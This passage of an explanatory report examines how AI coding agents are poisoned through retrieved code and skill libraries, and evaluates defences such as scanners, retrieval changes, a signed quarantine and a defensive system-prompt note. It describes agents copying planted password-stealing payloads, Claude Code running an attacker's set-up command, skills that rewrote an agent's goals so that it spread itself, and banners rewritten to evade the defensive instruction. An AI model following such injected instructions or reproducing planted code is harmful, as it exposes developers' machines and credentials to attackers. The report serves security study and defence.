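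The results therefore show that DeepSeek still copied poisoned examples with different agent software, but they don't establish that an ordinary installation of either product would supply those examples to the model. The paper also mentions compromising "six production coding agents", but it describes tests on only these two. The main experiment used six models.

### Which tools are exposed

A coding assistant is exposed to poisoned examples if it reads code that an attacker can influence and then writes new code. Most coding assistants do this, including the seven that Štorek and colleagues surveyed. Copies of malicious code spread more easily through a skill library, but they can also spread through a shared project, because one developer's generated code may later appear in a colleague's prompt.

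Attacks demonstrated on the same product can be very different. According to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026), Mozilla's researchers built a repository that contained no malicious code. Its set-up steps led to an error, and the suggested fix was a command that downloaded and ran the attacker's program. Claude Code followed the steps while setting up the project, which gave the attacker control of the developer's machine. It did not copy anything into new code.

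| Tool | Demonstration | What the tool did |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Renamed variable (Štorek and colleagues) | Wrote a weakness that was not in the existing code |
| Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Aider | Licence notice (Yeung) | Copied the notice because it told them to |
| OpenHands, Claude Code | EVOMAL (Wu and colleagues) | Copied planted code from skills the researchers supplied |
| Claude Code | Faulty set-up steps (Help Net Security) | Ran the attacker's program without copying it |

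EVOMAL is the only one of these demonstrations in which a model imitated a harmful example. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a commercial assistant found such an example with its own search and then copied it.

### An audit of 98,380 skills

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills for agents such as Claude Code from two public community registries in January 2026 and confirmed that 157 were malicious. One was a calculator that secretly gave an attacker control of the user's computer.

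The researchers searched for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads access keys, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords and recorded what it did. This left 762 skills with suspicious behaviour, which two of the researchers reviewed by hand. The registries removed all 157 confirmed skills after the researchers reported them.

The confirmed malicious skills made up 0.16% of the total, but that is a minimum. Each test run lasted no more than 60 seconds, so it could miss an attack that waited longer. When the researchers checked a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% (about eight) were attacks the tests had missed. The same share of all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates would add nearly 80 malicious skills. Most of the sample contained code that had not activated during the test, and some of that code could also have been harmful.

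One actor, who used templates to impersonate well-known brands, was responsible for 54% of the 157 skills, so the count overstates the number of independent attackers.

Wu and colleagues correctly cite this audit as evidence that malicious skills already exist. Liu and colleagues studied skills that a user installs and an agent then follows or runs, and did not test whether agents used the skills as models for new code. About 84% of the harmful elements they found were in the skills' instruction files, and 8.5% were in executable code. Much of this material may therefore be unsuitable for an attack like EVOMAL, which needs working code that a model will reproduce.

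### The campaigns of 2026

Other stores had a much higher share of malicious skills. One is ClawHub, a marketplace for users of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. In February, the security company Koi (2026) reported that 341 of ClawHub's 2,857 skills, or 12%, were malicious. By 16 February, the count had reached 824 out of more than 10,700. Publishing there required only a GitHub account at least a week old, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026).

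Of the 341 skills, 335 told users to install another program before using the skill, and that program stole their data. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports the same trick in a larger collection from ClawHub, where 607 of 703 malicious skills (86%) required a fake prerequisite. Unit 42, a security research team, describes skills that told the agent, rather than the user, to decode and run a program from the internet.

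These counts include many near-duplicates. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub and notes that attackers often republish the same skill under a new name. Attackers, not language models, did the copying in these campaigns.

Later campaigns also relied on people or agents installing something. In July, Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) described about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or as servers that connect agents to other software. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code to steal passwords and access keys.

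In November, researchers at AIR Security found fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills that installed a Windows trojan. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 487 public repositories still carried it. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies of a repository made by GitHub users. The number of repositories containing a malicious file therefore does not show how often models reproduce it.

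Two of the skills described in *MalSkillBench* came closer to a self-spreading attack. A script in these skills rewrote the agent's prompt to make spreading itself one of the agent's goals. Even so, the agent would be following new instructions rather than imitating code.

Attackers may have had little reason to rely on a model copying their code. A fake prerequisite can steal passwords as soon as someone installs it, whereas an attack through copying works only after a model retrieves the planted code and reproduces it in working order, and someone runs the result.

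### The nearest real incidents

*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes the closest real case, a change made on 28 February 2026 to an open-source cryptocurrency trading agent, with Claude Opus recorded as a co-author. The change added a package that offered useful cryptocurrency functions and contained no malware itself, but automatically installed a second package that stole passwords and keys and could give the attackers access to users' funds. Pezo's company, ReversingLabs, links the campaign to a North Korean group.

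The attackers had published more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months. Pezo suspects that they wrote the packages' detailed README files to attract coding agents. If so, the case would resemble the attack by Ye and colleagues, which used planted documents to recommend a package to the model. But Pezo reports no evidence that Claude saw an example using the package and copied it. The co-author label also doesn't show whether Claude or the human developer chose the package.

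The OECD's incident database entry, *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026), treats the case as direct harm from AI-assisted development. Its AI-written summary mentions theft of cryptocurrency, but Pezo describes the attackers gaining access to funds, which does not confirm a theft.

A field experiment showed that agents inside real companies will install packages named in bad documentation. Researchers found 120 websites whose documentation for AI agents referred to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. They registered some of the names and put up harmless packages that reported each installation. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, published in August 2026, a package reported an installation at a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour, and a few dozen more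 followed. The experiment did not test whether the agents copied any code.

One accidental case suggests how widely an error in a skill can spread. According to an article on longform.social, a developer used AI to write a collection of skills, and a package name that a model had invented ended up in 237 GitHub repositories. A security researcher registered the name in January 2026. There was no attacker, and people copying the skills could have spread the name just as easily as models could.

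### Why a real case would be hard to recognise

An investigator might find the unbounded write from the poisoned logging function in a company's product. A developer could have made the same mistake, and a model could have written it without seeing a poisoned example, as Code Llama did with other weaknesses in Gadey and colleagues' clean runs. The company would usually fix the fault and have little reason to ask which example the model had seen.

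An investigator trying to trace generated code to a poisoned example would need a record of the prompt, but none of the assistants in the survey by Štorek and colleagues let developers log what went into it. By the time anyone investigates, the poisoned example may also have disappeared from its store, and the copy may have a different name.

The project's history may not help much, because a co-author label can show that a model contributed to a change, but not which lines it wrote or what it had read. Attackers can also forge authorship. The security company Panther found that attackers in a campaign related to the one Pezo described made malicious repositories look like the work of trusted developers.

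Even with a full record, finding a similar example in the prompt would not prove that it caused the weakness. The investigator would have to run the same request several times with and without the example and compare the results.

Openly malicious payloads should be easier to trace. Code that sends passwords to a particular server is unlikely to appear by chance, and security companies already search public code for the addresses of such servers. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore some evidence that copying has not spread this kind of malware widely through public code. It is much weaker evidence about private code, or about planted weaknesses that look like ordinary mistakes.

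## Can scanning, signing or different retrieval keep poisoned code out?

A defender can act when code enters the store, when the retriever chooses examples, or when an agent saves code it has written. Scanning code as it enters the store has worked poorly in tests. Detectors that caught planted skills either flagged many harmless ones too or relied on a detail that an attacker could change. Researchers have done little testing of retrieval changes on code. Keeping the tools an agent writes out of its searchable library until somebody approves them gives the strongest guarantee, but it only stops copies from spreading and removes much of the benefit of letting the agent write tools.

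### Screening code at the entrance

Wu and colleagues tried four detectors on EVOMAL. A name blocklist rejects skills whose names or imports match known malware. The code scanner Bandit looks for risky patterns in Python. The other two detectors are language models that process the skill as text. Llama Guard labels unsafe content, and Prompt Guard, a small classifier, recognises prompt injection. The researchers ran each detector on the eight planted skills and the 232 ordinary ones, then on the malicious and clean skills the agents had written.

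| Detector | Planted skills caught | Ordinary skills wrongly flagged | Agents' malicious copies caught | Agents' clean skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name blocklist | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Code scanner | 100% | 8% | 85% | 19% |
| Code scanner, payload slightly changed | 25% | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Safety classifier | 25% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Injection classifier | 100% | 47% | 11% | 43% |

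The injection classifier found all eight planted skills, but it also flagged 47% of the ordinary ones. A reviewer would have had to read about 109 harmless skills to find the eight malicious ones. The work would be far worse in a large marketplace, where malicious skills are rarer. Suppose that a detector catches a share *s* of malicious skills and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, and that a share *p* of all skills are malicious. The share of its alarms that are genuine is:

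$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

Liu and colleagues confirmed that 0.16% of the skills in their audit were malicious. At that rate, a detector that caught every malicious skill but also flagged 47% of harmless ones would raise about 300 alarms for each malicious skill it found.

The classifier did even worse on the agents' own code, flagging 43% of the clean skills but only 11% of the malicious copies. Flagging the same number of skills at random would have caught more malicious copies.

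The code scanner performed much worse after the researchers changed how the payload sent its data, because nearly all its earlier detections had depended on recognising one common method of sending it. The figures for planted skills are also less reliable than they look, because all eight skills had the same banner and payload and so amount to little more than one test of each detector.

Wu and colleagues report that the blocklist caught none of the planted skills because the skills had ordinary names. But they also say that they put all the planted names on the list, so it should have caught every one. The 0% would make sense only if the list had been compiled before anyone discovered the attack. The blocklist's failure on the copies is easier to explain, because the agents chose new names for them.

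### Scanners made for skill marketplaces

Scanners designed for agent skills have the same trade-off between missed malware and false alarms. *MalSkillBench* tested several on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Sentry Skill Scanner caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 937 harmless ones (23%). VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, wrongly flagged four harmless skills but caught 21.6% of the malicious ones. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, about one in 150 of Sentry's alarms would be correct, compared with roughly one in four of VirusTotal's.

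The choice of test skills can reverse the ranking of scanners. VirusTotal was among the best detectors of malicious skills collected from real marketplaces, probably because attackers often republish malware that antivirus companies already know. A marketplace that chose its scanner based on that result would be badly prepared for a new attack.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a similar benchmark that combined 9,740 skills from 13 public sources, reports much the same problem. Detectors trained on examples caught most of the malware but also flagged too many unfamiliar harmless skills, while ready-made scanners raised fewer false alarms but missed far more malware. Results also vary widely among scanners already in use. In *Context Matters* (2026), a study of skill marketplaces, the share of skills flagged ranged from 17% for Cisco's scanner to 42% for the OpenClaw scanner on ClawHub.

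*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports much better results for its scanner, SkillFortify, which caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. However, the researchers generated the harmless skills to contain no malicious behaviour, so the test gives little evidence of how the scanner would treat real skills that read passwords or contact a server for good reasons. Simple pattern matching found all 250, and the tool's more advanced analysis of how information moves through a skill found no others.

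All these benchmarks cover skills that a person installs or an agent runs. They do not measure whether a scanner would recognise a payload in a new tool that an agent has written.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Wu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument against relying on checks at the entrance. Their Theorem 1 covers any defence that sees only what the attacker submitted and which skills the agent calls by name, and never the code the agent writes. Let *E* be the event that a planted skill gets past the defence and into the prompt, and *C* the event that the agent copies it. The theorem says that the defence makes no difference to copying after that point:

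$$P(C\mid E,\ \text{defence})=P(C\mid E,\ \text{no defence})$$

The proof assumes that, once the planted skill is in the prompt, the defence leaves everything else unchanged, including the model, the system prompt, the other retrieved skills, how code runs and the rule for saving it. If the model's random choices are also the same, it must write the same code with or without the defence.

The conclusion therefore follows almost directly from the assumptions. The theorem shows only that checks at the entrance must work by keeping planted skills out of the prompt, so such checks can still be useful. In the main experiment, a check that halved the number of prompts containing planted skills, for every type of task, would also have halved DeepSeek's self-poisoning rate, from 41.8% to 20.9%. A check that caught every planted skill would have reduced the rate to zero.

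The result also has to be applied to each task separately, because multiplying averages can give the wrong figure. Suppose every prompt contains a planted skill, and the agent copies it on 80% of one kind of task and 20% of another, equally common kind. The agent then copies on half of all tasks. If a check kept planted skills away from the tasks with the 80% rate, the agent would still copy on 10% of all tasks, whereas multiplying the averages would give 25% (half of 50%). DeepSeek's copying varied widely between projects, so catching the few skills it is most likely to copy could help more than the averages suggest.

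The theorem does not cover scanners that read the agent's own code, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The table's poor results for such scanners apply only to the products tested, and a better detector could still succeed.

### Changing which examples the model sees

Adjusting the retriever's settings did not help much against EVOMAL. Wu and colleagues tried dropping every skill with a similarity score of 0.65 or more, in case planted skills matched tasks suspiciously well. This removed no planted skills, because they all scored between 0.40 and 0.65, as ordinary ones did. Retrieving three skills instead of five lowered DeepSeek's self-poisoning rate from 41.8% to 30.7%, but also gave the agent fewer useful examples. Rewording the request did little against the attack by Gadey and colleagues, because the retriever still found every poisoned function.

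Lin and colleagues suggest two other changes: using the second-best match, or choosing at random from several close matches. They left both for future work, and apparently no one has published a test of either on poisoned code.

Retrieving the second-best match instead of the best could easily backfire. When Lin and colleagues planted one function per request, vulnerable code ranked first for 38% of requests. It probably ranked second for many others, just behind the corrected version of the same function, so this rule might have put vulnerable code in more prompts. An attacker who knew the rule could also design code to rank second.

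Choosing at random has more promise against a single poisoned function. Suppose that the system takes three examples at random from the ten best matches, and that *m* of those ten are poisoned. The chance that at least one poisoned example reaches the prompt is:

$$1-\frac{\binom{10-m}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}}$$

If the system picks three of the top ten functions at random, a single poisoned function among the ten has a 30% chance of reaching the prompt. That would be a large improvement over taking the top three, which put Gadey and colleagues' functions in the prompt every time. But an attacker who got five functions into the top ten would have a 92% chance of getting at least one into the prompt. The best genuine example would also reach the prompt only 30% of the time, which would undo much of the benefit of a good retriever.

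Other methods look for signs of manipulation in the documents the retriever returns. RAGMask, described in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), hides one part of a document at a time and recalculates the score for how well the document matches the request. If hiding a short string sharply lowers the score, somebody may have added that string to improve the document's rank. This might work against the meaningless strings that Ye and colleagues added to their documents. It should do little against the poisoned logging function, which matches the request because it really is a logging function.

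*GuardRAG* (2026) groups retrieved documents by meaning and removes groups that look coordinated. It reduced poisoning in question answering. According to the paper, however, the method weakens when only a few poisoned documents are retrieved, and it may remove harmless documents that happen to agree. Both limitations apply to code, because Gadey and colleagues needed only one poisoned function per request, and harmless functions for the same job often look alike.

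### Looking for a retriever's backdoor

Li and colleagues tested whether existing detectors could find the vulnerable functions planted for their backdoored retrievers. Activation clustering groups stored functions by the retriever's internal representation of them and looks for a separate cluster. Spectral signatures measure how far each function deviates from the rest. KillBadCode looks for tokens that seem out of place in ordinary code and removes every function containing them.

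Activation clustering found 55% to 75% of the planted functions and KillBadCode found 55% to 70%, depending on the word that activated the backdoor. Spectral signatures found none of the planted functions.

KillBadCode's apparent success was accidental. It did not flag the unusual name that the attacker had used as a signal, and it flagged exactly the same tokens in a knowledge base with no poisoned code. It was removing ordinary functions, and some of the planted ones happened to contain the same tokens. Li and colleagues do not report how many harmless functions activation clustering flagged, so that method's results could be equally misleading.

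The detectors found more of the functions planted for older attacks. KillBadCode, for example, caught all of them for two of the three words. But the researchers had planted more functions for those attacks to make them as effective as the new one, and a larger group is easier to notice. With only ten functions planted, the detectors could not reliably detect any of the older attacks either.

### Answering from each example separately

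Some methods for question answering have a certified guarantee that a limited number of poisoned documents cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced one called RobustRAG, which splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A poisoned passage can affect only the answer from its own group.

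In the version that *DenialRAG* (2026) describes, the groups vote. Suppose that *a* clean groups give the right answer, *b* clean groups give the most common wrong answer, and *m* groups contain poison. At worst, all *m* poisoned groups support that wrong answer, so the right one still wins if:

$$a>b+m$$

For example, if three of ten groups are poisoned, six clean votes for the right answer would beat three poisoned votes and one clean vote for a wrong answer. If five groups are poisoned, five clean votes for the right answer could only tie. If six are poisoned, the attacker could win outright.

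Later methods refine this approach. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), designed for web search, gives more weight to documents that the search engine ranks as reliable. *RAGSentinel* (2026) filters out documents that disagree with the consensus. When there was no attack, it left the model's accuracy on one set of questions unchanged at 82%. *RAGuard* (2026) compares the model's answer using all the documents with its answers when each document is left out in turn. It limits its claims to factual questions.

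Nobody appears to have tested a certified method of this kind on code generation. One difficulty is that it is harder to see whether two groups agree on code than on the answer to a factual question, which is usually short. Ten correct logging functions could all differ in names and structure. A vote on their text would then find no majority, and combining them token by token might produce a program that doesn't run.

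A model that sees only one code example may also be unable to finish the job, because one example may show how to connect to a database and another how a company reports errors. And a majority of separate programs could share a weakness without any poisoning. Code Llama, for example, often wrote code vulnerable to cross-site scripting even when its examples were harmless.

A version for code could compare what the programs do instead of how they are written. For the logging function, it could send each program an overlong message and reject any that write past the end of the buffer. But someone would have to think of that test first, and a team that had it could run it on a single program without comparing several.

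### Removing suspicious text before the model reads it

*CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that cleans retrieved code instead of rejecting it, editing only the copy that goes to the model. The filter parses the code and examines comments, text strings, names and blocks that stand out but have little connection to the rest of the program. It has three layers, and anything one layer flags skips the slower checks that follow.

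The first layer uses fixed rules to find phrases that try to override instructions, invisible characters and conspicuous but disconnected code.

The next layer looks for strange text, such as strings produced by an automated search. A small local model calculates how surprising each token *zᵢ* is, given the text before it:

$$r_i=-\log q(z_i\mid z_{<i})$$

A token with a probability of 0.5 scores about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 scores about 6.9. The filter focuses on the most surprising tokens in each part, because an average over the whole file could hide a short payload. It then compares each part's result with results from clean parts of the same type.

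The last layer is for natural-looking text, such as the renamed variables in XOXO. The filter replaces a name or comment with a neutral one and measures how much the local model's next prediction changes. If *P* and *Q* are the predicted probabilities before and after the replacement, and *M* is their average, the measure is:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

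KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if replacing the text leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a high score suggests that the original text was strongly influencing the model's output.

Cheng and colleagues tested the CodeSentinel filter on six attacks, including XOXO and the comment attack by Jenko and colleagues. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful parts found with the share of flags that were correct. CodeSentinel averaged 0.80, the score a filter would get if it had 80% on both measures. The best of three earlier detectors averaged 0.70. CodeSentinel did best on the comment attack (0.90) and worst on CoTDeceptor (0.66), which disguises code to mislead models that check it for weaknesses.

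The filter also reduced the attack success rate on three commercial models, from 27.1% to 7.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 18.3% to 5.8% on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini and from 24.1% to 8.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The filter performed worse on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers left XOXO out of the data used to set the filter's thresholds, its F1 on that attack fell from 0.80 to 0.67. They also tried three attacks designed with knowledge of how the filter works. For these they appear to have used a different score, the chance that the filter rates a random harmful part as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The filter's score fell from 0.82 to 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62, so it kept little more than a third of its advantage over guessing against the most effective attack.

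Cleaning can also break harmless code. On MBPP, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by 6.2 percentage points. On RepoBench, a set of tasks from real projects, exact matches fell by 32.7 points from 100%. No code model completes every such task perfectly, so the measure probably compares the cleaned code with the original. If so, the filter altered about a third of the harmless samples.

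CodeSentinel targets hidden instructions and misleading text, and its tests did not include copied weaknesses. It might remove the comment in EVOMAL's banner, but the payload is working code connected to the rest of the tool. CodeSentinel has even less to detect in the poisoned logging function, because the call to `sprintf` is ordinary C used where a programmer would normally use it. The call's influence on the model doesn't indicate an attack either, since any good example influences what the model writes.

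### Checking the code that the model writes

A check on the output can catch malicious code without identifying the example it came from, but it has to run before the code does. Wu and colleagues tested a filter that looked for code resembling their payload whenever an agent tried to save a new skill. It kept every malicious skill out of the library, but the agent ran each skill before saving it, so the filter did not prevent theft. The payload contacted the attacker's server on 49 of the 153 tasks. The filter also wrongly flagged 17% of harmless functions that reported usage data in a similar way to the payload.

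Static analysis also misses many ordinary weaknesses. Li and colleagues ran Bandit on the same 100 Python programs that human reviewers had assessed to check the language-model judge. Bandit caught 11 of the 52 vulnerable programs (21.2%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 48 safe ones (6.2%). The judge missed far fewer vulnerable programs but wrongly flagged more safe ones. A team could run both, but would still miss some weaknesses and get more false alarms.

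A scanner may also check for the wrong kind of harm. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in Bandit's warnings between code written with poisoned documents and code written with clean ones. This is unsurprising because their attack changes which package a program imports. The line that imports a malicious package looks the same as one that imports a safe package, and the malware is in the package itself.

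A dependency allow-list deals with this more directly by permitting only packages the company has approved. Ye and colleagues discuss this defence but did not test it, and they worry that it would entrench packages that are already popular. An allow-list should stop their attack, whatever the model has read, as long as the attacker's package is not on the list. It would not help against the unbounded write, which needs no new package, or against EVOMAL, whose payload uses only Python's standard library.

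Ye and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V3 could spot their attack in the retrieved documents, the full prompt or the finished code. It succeeded only some of the time. Checking the finished code took the least computation but was less accurate, and checking every retrieved document took a lot of computation.

### Signing and quarantine

A digital signature shows who approved a piece of code and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the code is safe. Wu and colleagues considered a library that serves only signed skills and concluded that its effect depends entirely on who can get a signature. The restriction keeps planted skills out if attackers cannot get one, but makes no difference if anyone can.

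Their own proposal, the signed-quarantine gate, applies the idea to skills that the agent writes. It divides the library into an indexed level, which the retriever can search, and a quarantine level, which it cannot. Every new skill from the agent goes into quarantine. A curator, either a person or a team, reviews each skill for the indexed level and signs its full record, including the name, description and code. The curator also enters the skill's identity and storage location in a log that nobody can alter.

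When the agent starts another task, the retriever returns a skill only if it has a valid signature and the log points to that stored item. The agent does not have the curator's key, so it cannot sign its own work. If the agent copies a signed skill exactly, including the signature, the retriever still does not return the copy, because the log points to the original and not to the copy in quarantine.

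Wu and colleagues prove that, with the gate in place, a malicious skill written by the agent has a negligible chance of being retrieved in a later task, whichever model the agent uses and whatever the banner contains. In the branching formula *ρ* = *cqφ*, the gate reduces *q*, the number of times the retriever returns a copy, to almost zero. The copying that continued with Qwen3 after the planted skills were gone should therefore almost stop.

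The guarantee does not cover the original attack. If the curator signs a planted skill by mistake, the agent can still copy it on every task that retrieves it, and each copy can run and steal passwords. DeepSeek's 41.8% result in the main experiment would therefore stay about the same until somebody removed the planted skills.

The proof also assumes that quarantined code cannot reach the model by another route, such as an error message, a saved conversation or a summary of past work. This condition is hard to meet for a coding agent. If the agent also puts the copied code into its current project, it may later find that code through an ordinary file search, which the gate does not control.

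The largest drawback is that the agent could never reuse the skills it writes, which is the main reason to have such a library, because the proof requires those skills to stay in quarantine. An operator would want the curator to move good skills into the indexed level. The guarantee would then depend on how often the curator approves a malicious skill, which Wu and colleagues do not analyse. They support the gate with a proof but have not tested it, so the amount of review it would need is also unknown, though an agent in their main experiment could have produced up to 153 new skills in a single pass.

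The branching model gives a rough idea of how careful the curator would have to be. If the curator wrongly approves a share *e* of malicious copies and the library replaces a share *r* of its skills each round, the number of malicious skills falls only if:

$$e<\frac{r}{c\,q\,\phi}$$

For Qwen3, Wu and colleagues estimated *cqφ* at 7.33. With half the library replaced each round, the curator could miss at most about 7% of the copies and still stop the spread. The true limit is probably higher, because copies spread much more slowly in the experiment than the estimate predicted. But if the library never removes old skills (*r* = 0), even a very careful curator would only slow the growth.

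## Can the model be told how to use retrieved code safely?

An operator who cannot review every stored item can still add guidance to the prompt. Researchers have tried telling the model which parts of retrieved code not to copy and how to write the requested code securely. An instruction against copying unnecessary structure almost eliminated the copying in EVOMAL, but it may only work when the payload is separate from the task. Security advice targets weaknesses inside the task code, such as the unbounded write. In the one independent test against poisoned functions, this advice stopped between a quarter and a half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

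### An instruction not to copy the banner

Wu and colleagues designed a counter-prompt, a short note in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its agent). In it, they warn the model that retrieved tools may contain chains of decorators, registration calls, and comments disguised as project requirements. They tell the model that none of these is mandatory, that they may be signs of tampering, and that it should leave them out, along with any helper functions, unless the user's task directly needs them.

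With this note in place, none of the six models copied a banner on more than two of the 153 main tasks (1.3%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 64 copies to one. The payload did not contact the attacker's server in any of the 918 runs. On SWE-bench Pro, the highest rate was two of 114 tasks (1.8%).

The counter-prompt worked about as well with the five types of imitation malware, the targeted attacks and the five-round experiment, where the rate stayed at or below 2.6% with one exception. Devstral's rate was 6.7% on the pytest fixture tasks, which is the source of the paper's claim that the defence reduces self-poisoning to "at most 6.7%". That figure is a single copy in 15 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 30%.

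The note has to be specific. A shortened version and a paraphrase kept DeepSeek's rate between 0% and 0.7%. Two vaguer warnings, which mentioned security but did not tell the model to leave out banner-like code, gave rates of 30.1% and 31.4%. The rate with no defence was 41.8%, but it varied by several points between runs, so the vaguer warnings may have done nothing.

### Banners rewritten to get past it

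Wu and colleagues also rewrote the banner in several ways to get past the counter-prompt, again using DeepSeek.

| Change to the banner | Without the counter-prompt | With the counter-prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 0.7% |
| New names for its functions and settings | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Claims of greater official authority | 30.1% | 0.7% |
| No commanding language | 28.8% | 0.7% |
| Wording spread through the file | 30.1% | 0.7% |
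| Payload made to look necessary for the task | 6.5% | 1.3% |

Another version told the model to ignore the security note, and the rate was again 1.3%. The result for renamed functions shows that the model was not just avoiding the note's example names.

The last row of the table is the least reassuring. The banner in that row was designed to exploit the exception for code that the task directly needs. The counter-prompt reduced the copies from ten to two, so a fifth remained, compared with one in 64 for the original banner. The counts are very small, and the attack was weak even without the counter-prompt, but this version most closely resembles a payload that belongs to the task.

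These changes were written by hand, without a long search. Wu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who had the exact text of the note could optimise a banner against it. The automated searches described earlier, which tried thousands of names or comments, suggest that such an attacker could do better than these few rewrites did.

### What the instruction costs

The counter-prompt adds only a few lines of text, but it could make the agent less useful, so Wu and colleagues measured how often the agent finished its work and submitted a solution within 15 steps. No model's completion rate fell by a statistically significant amount. MiniMax's rate rose by 14.4 percentage points when there was no attack, perhaps because it spent fewer steps copying standard code.

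This test would have missed a moderate loss. If an agent completes a share *p* of its tasks and each version runs on *n* tasks, the smallest drop that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

$$d\approx2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The statistics for MiniMax imply that it completed about half its tasks. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 153, *d* is 16 percentage points. A real drop of five points would be statistically significant only about one time in seven. Both versions used the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would have been more sensitive.

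Submitting a solution also doesn't mean that it works. The researchers did not report whether the new tools were correct, and the counter-prompt could plausibly make some of them worse. For example, web frameworks often use a decorator to check that a user has logged in, and some projects reject files without a standard header. If the counter-prompt makes the model treat decorators and official-looking comments as suspicious, the model might leave out the login check or the header. The tasks in the experiment were to write small standalone tools, which rarely need either.

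The agents did copy harmless code less often. In the control runs without a banner or payload, DeepSeek's copying rate fell from 13.7% to 2.0%, and Devstral's fell from 11.8% to 6.5%. The other four models rarely copied anything in these runs, so their rates could not fall much.

### Why it is a soft control

Wu and colleagues describe the counter-prompt as a soft control that depends on the model. It makes copying less likely, but nothing in the software forces a model to follow it. Their signed-quarantine gate, by contrast, works the same way for any model. No agent includes the counter-prompt by default, so it protects only agents whose operators have added it.

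The effect hardly varied across models in the main test, where all six ended at or below 1.3%. The clearest difference was in the control runs, where DeepSeek stopped copying on 18 of 21 tasks and Devstral on only 8 of 18. An operator who switches to another model would need to test the instruction again.

The paper reports no test of the counter-prompt on a payload without a banner. The instruction should still help, because it covers helper functions and tells the model to write only what the task requires. The control runs offer some indirect support, since their skills had no banner and DeepSeek still copied much less from them with the instruction in place. Devstral's copying changed less, which suggests that the protection could be inconsistent.

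A weakness in the task code is harder to address. In the logging function, the `sprintf` line does part of the requested job, so the exception for necessary code covers it. The instruction doesn't mention buffer sizes or safer functions. A model that follows it perfectly could remove every comment from the poisoned function and still keep the unbounded write.

### Adding security advice to the prompt

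In *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025), Lin, Wang and colleagues tried to solve this problem with CodeGuarder, which retrieves security advice along with code examples. Lin also led the study of planted vulnerabilities described earlier. In the paper's illustration, which involves nearly the same weakness as the logging function, GPT-4o copied `sprintf` from a poisoned example but switched to `snprintf` when the prompt also explained the danger.

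CodeGuarder builds its advice in advance from the 12,053 pairs of vulnerable and corrected functions in ReposVul. For each pair, DeepSeek-V3 receives the public description of the vulnerability, its CWE type and the differences between the two versions. It summarises what the function does, then explains the cause and the fix, each with a code example. Some vulnerabilities have several causes, so the pairs produce 15,087 entries.

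CodeGuarder retrieves by comparing the developer's request with the summary of the function's purpose rather than with the vulnerability report, because the request and the report may have little in common. For example, a developer may ask for a function that copies a string, while the report describes a memory error.

When a request arrives, DeepSeek-V3 divides it into smaller steps, such as reserving memory and copying text. An embedding retriever finds the closest entries for each step. CodeGuarder then estimates each step's risk by adding up the weights of its entries:

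$$W_i=\sum_{s\in S_i}w_s$$

*Sᵢ* is the set of entries retrieved for step *i*, and *w<sub>s</sub>* reflects how often the type of weakness in entry *s* appeared in an earlier study of code written by language models. CodeGuarder keeps the five steps with the highest totals and, without removing the poisoned example, adds their entries to the prompt after the request and the ordinary code examples.

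The weights vary widely between weaknesses. Null pointer errors (which involve references to memory that point nowhere) have a weight of 0.40, and buffer overflows have about 0.26. Any weakness missing from the earlier study gets 0.01. That study mainly listed memory and arithmetic errors, so SQL injection, path traversal and cross-site scripting all get the minimum. If each step had three entries, a step associated with null pointers would score 1.2 and one that builds a database query would score 0.03. In a request with more than five steps, CodeGuarder could drop the advice about the database query.

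### How well CodeGuarder did in its own tests

Lin and colleagues tested CodeGuarder on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Code Llama 13B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B. With no poisoning, the average share of programs rated secure rose from 60.8% to 73.1%. The paper calls this a 20.12% improvement, which is relative; the absolute rise is 12.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 gained the most (18 points) and DeepSeek-Coder the least (8 points). Of the four languages, Java improved the most, from 43% of programs secure to 62%, despite the low weights for common web weaknesses.

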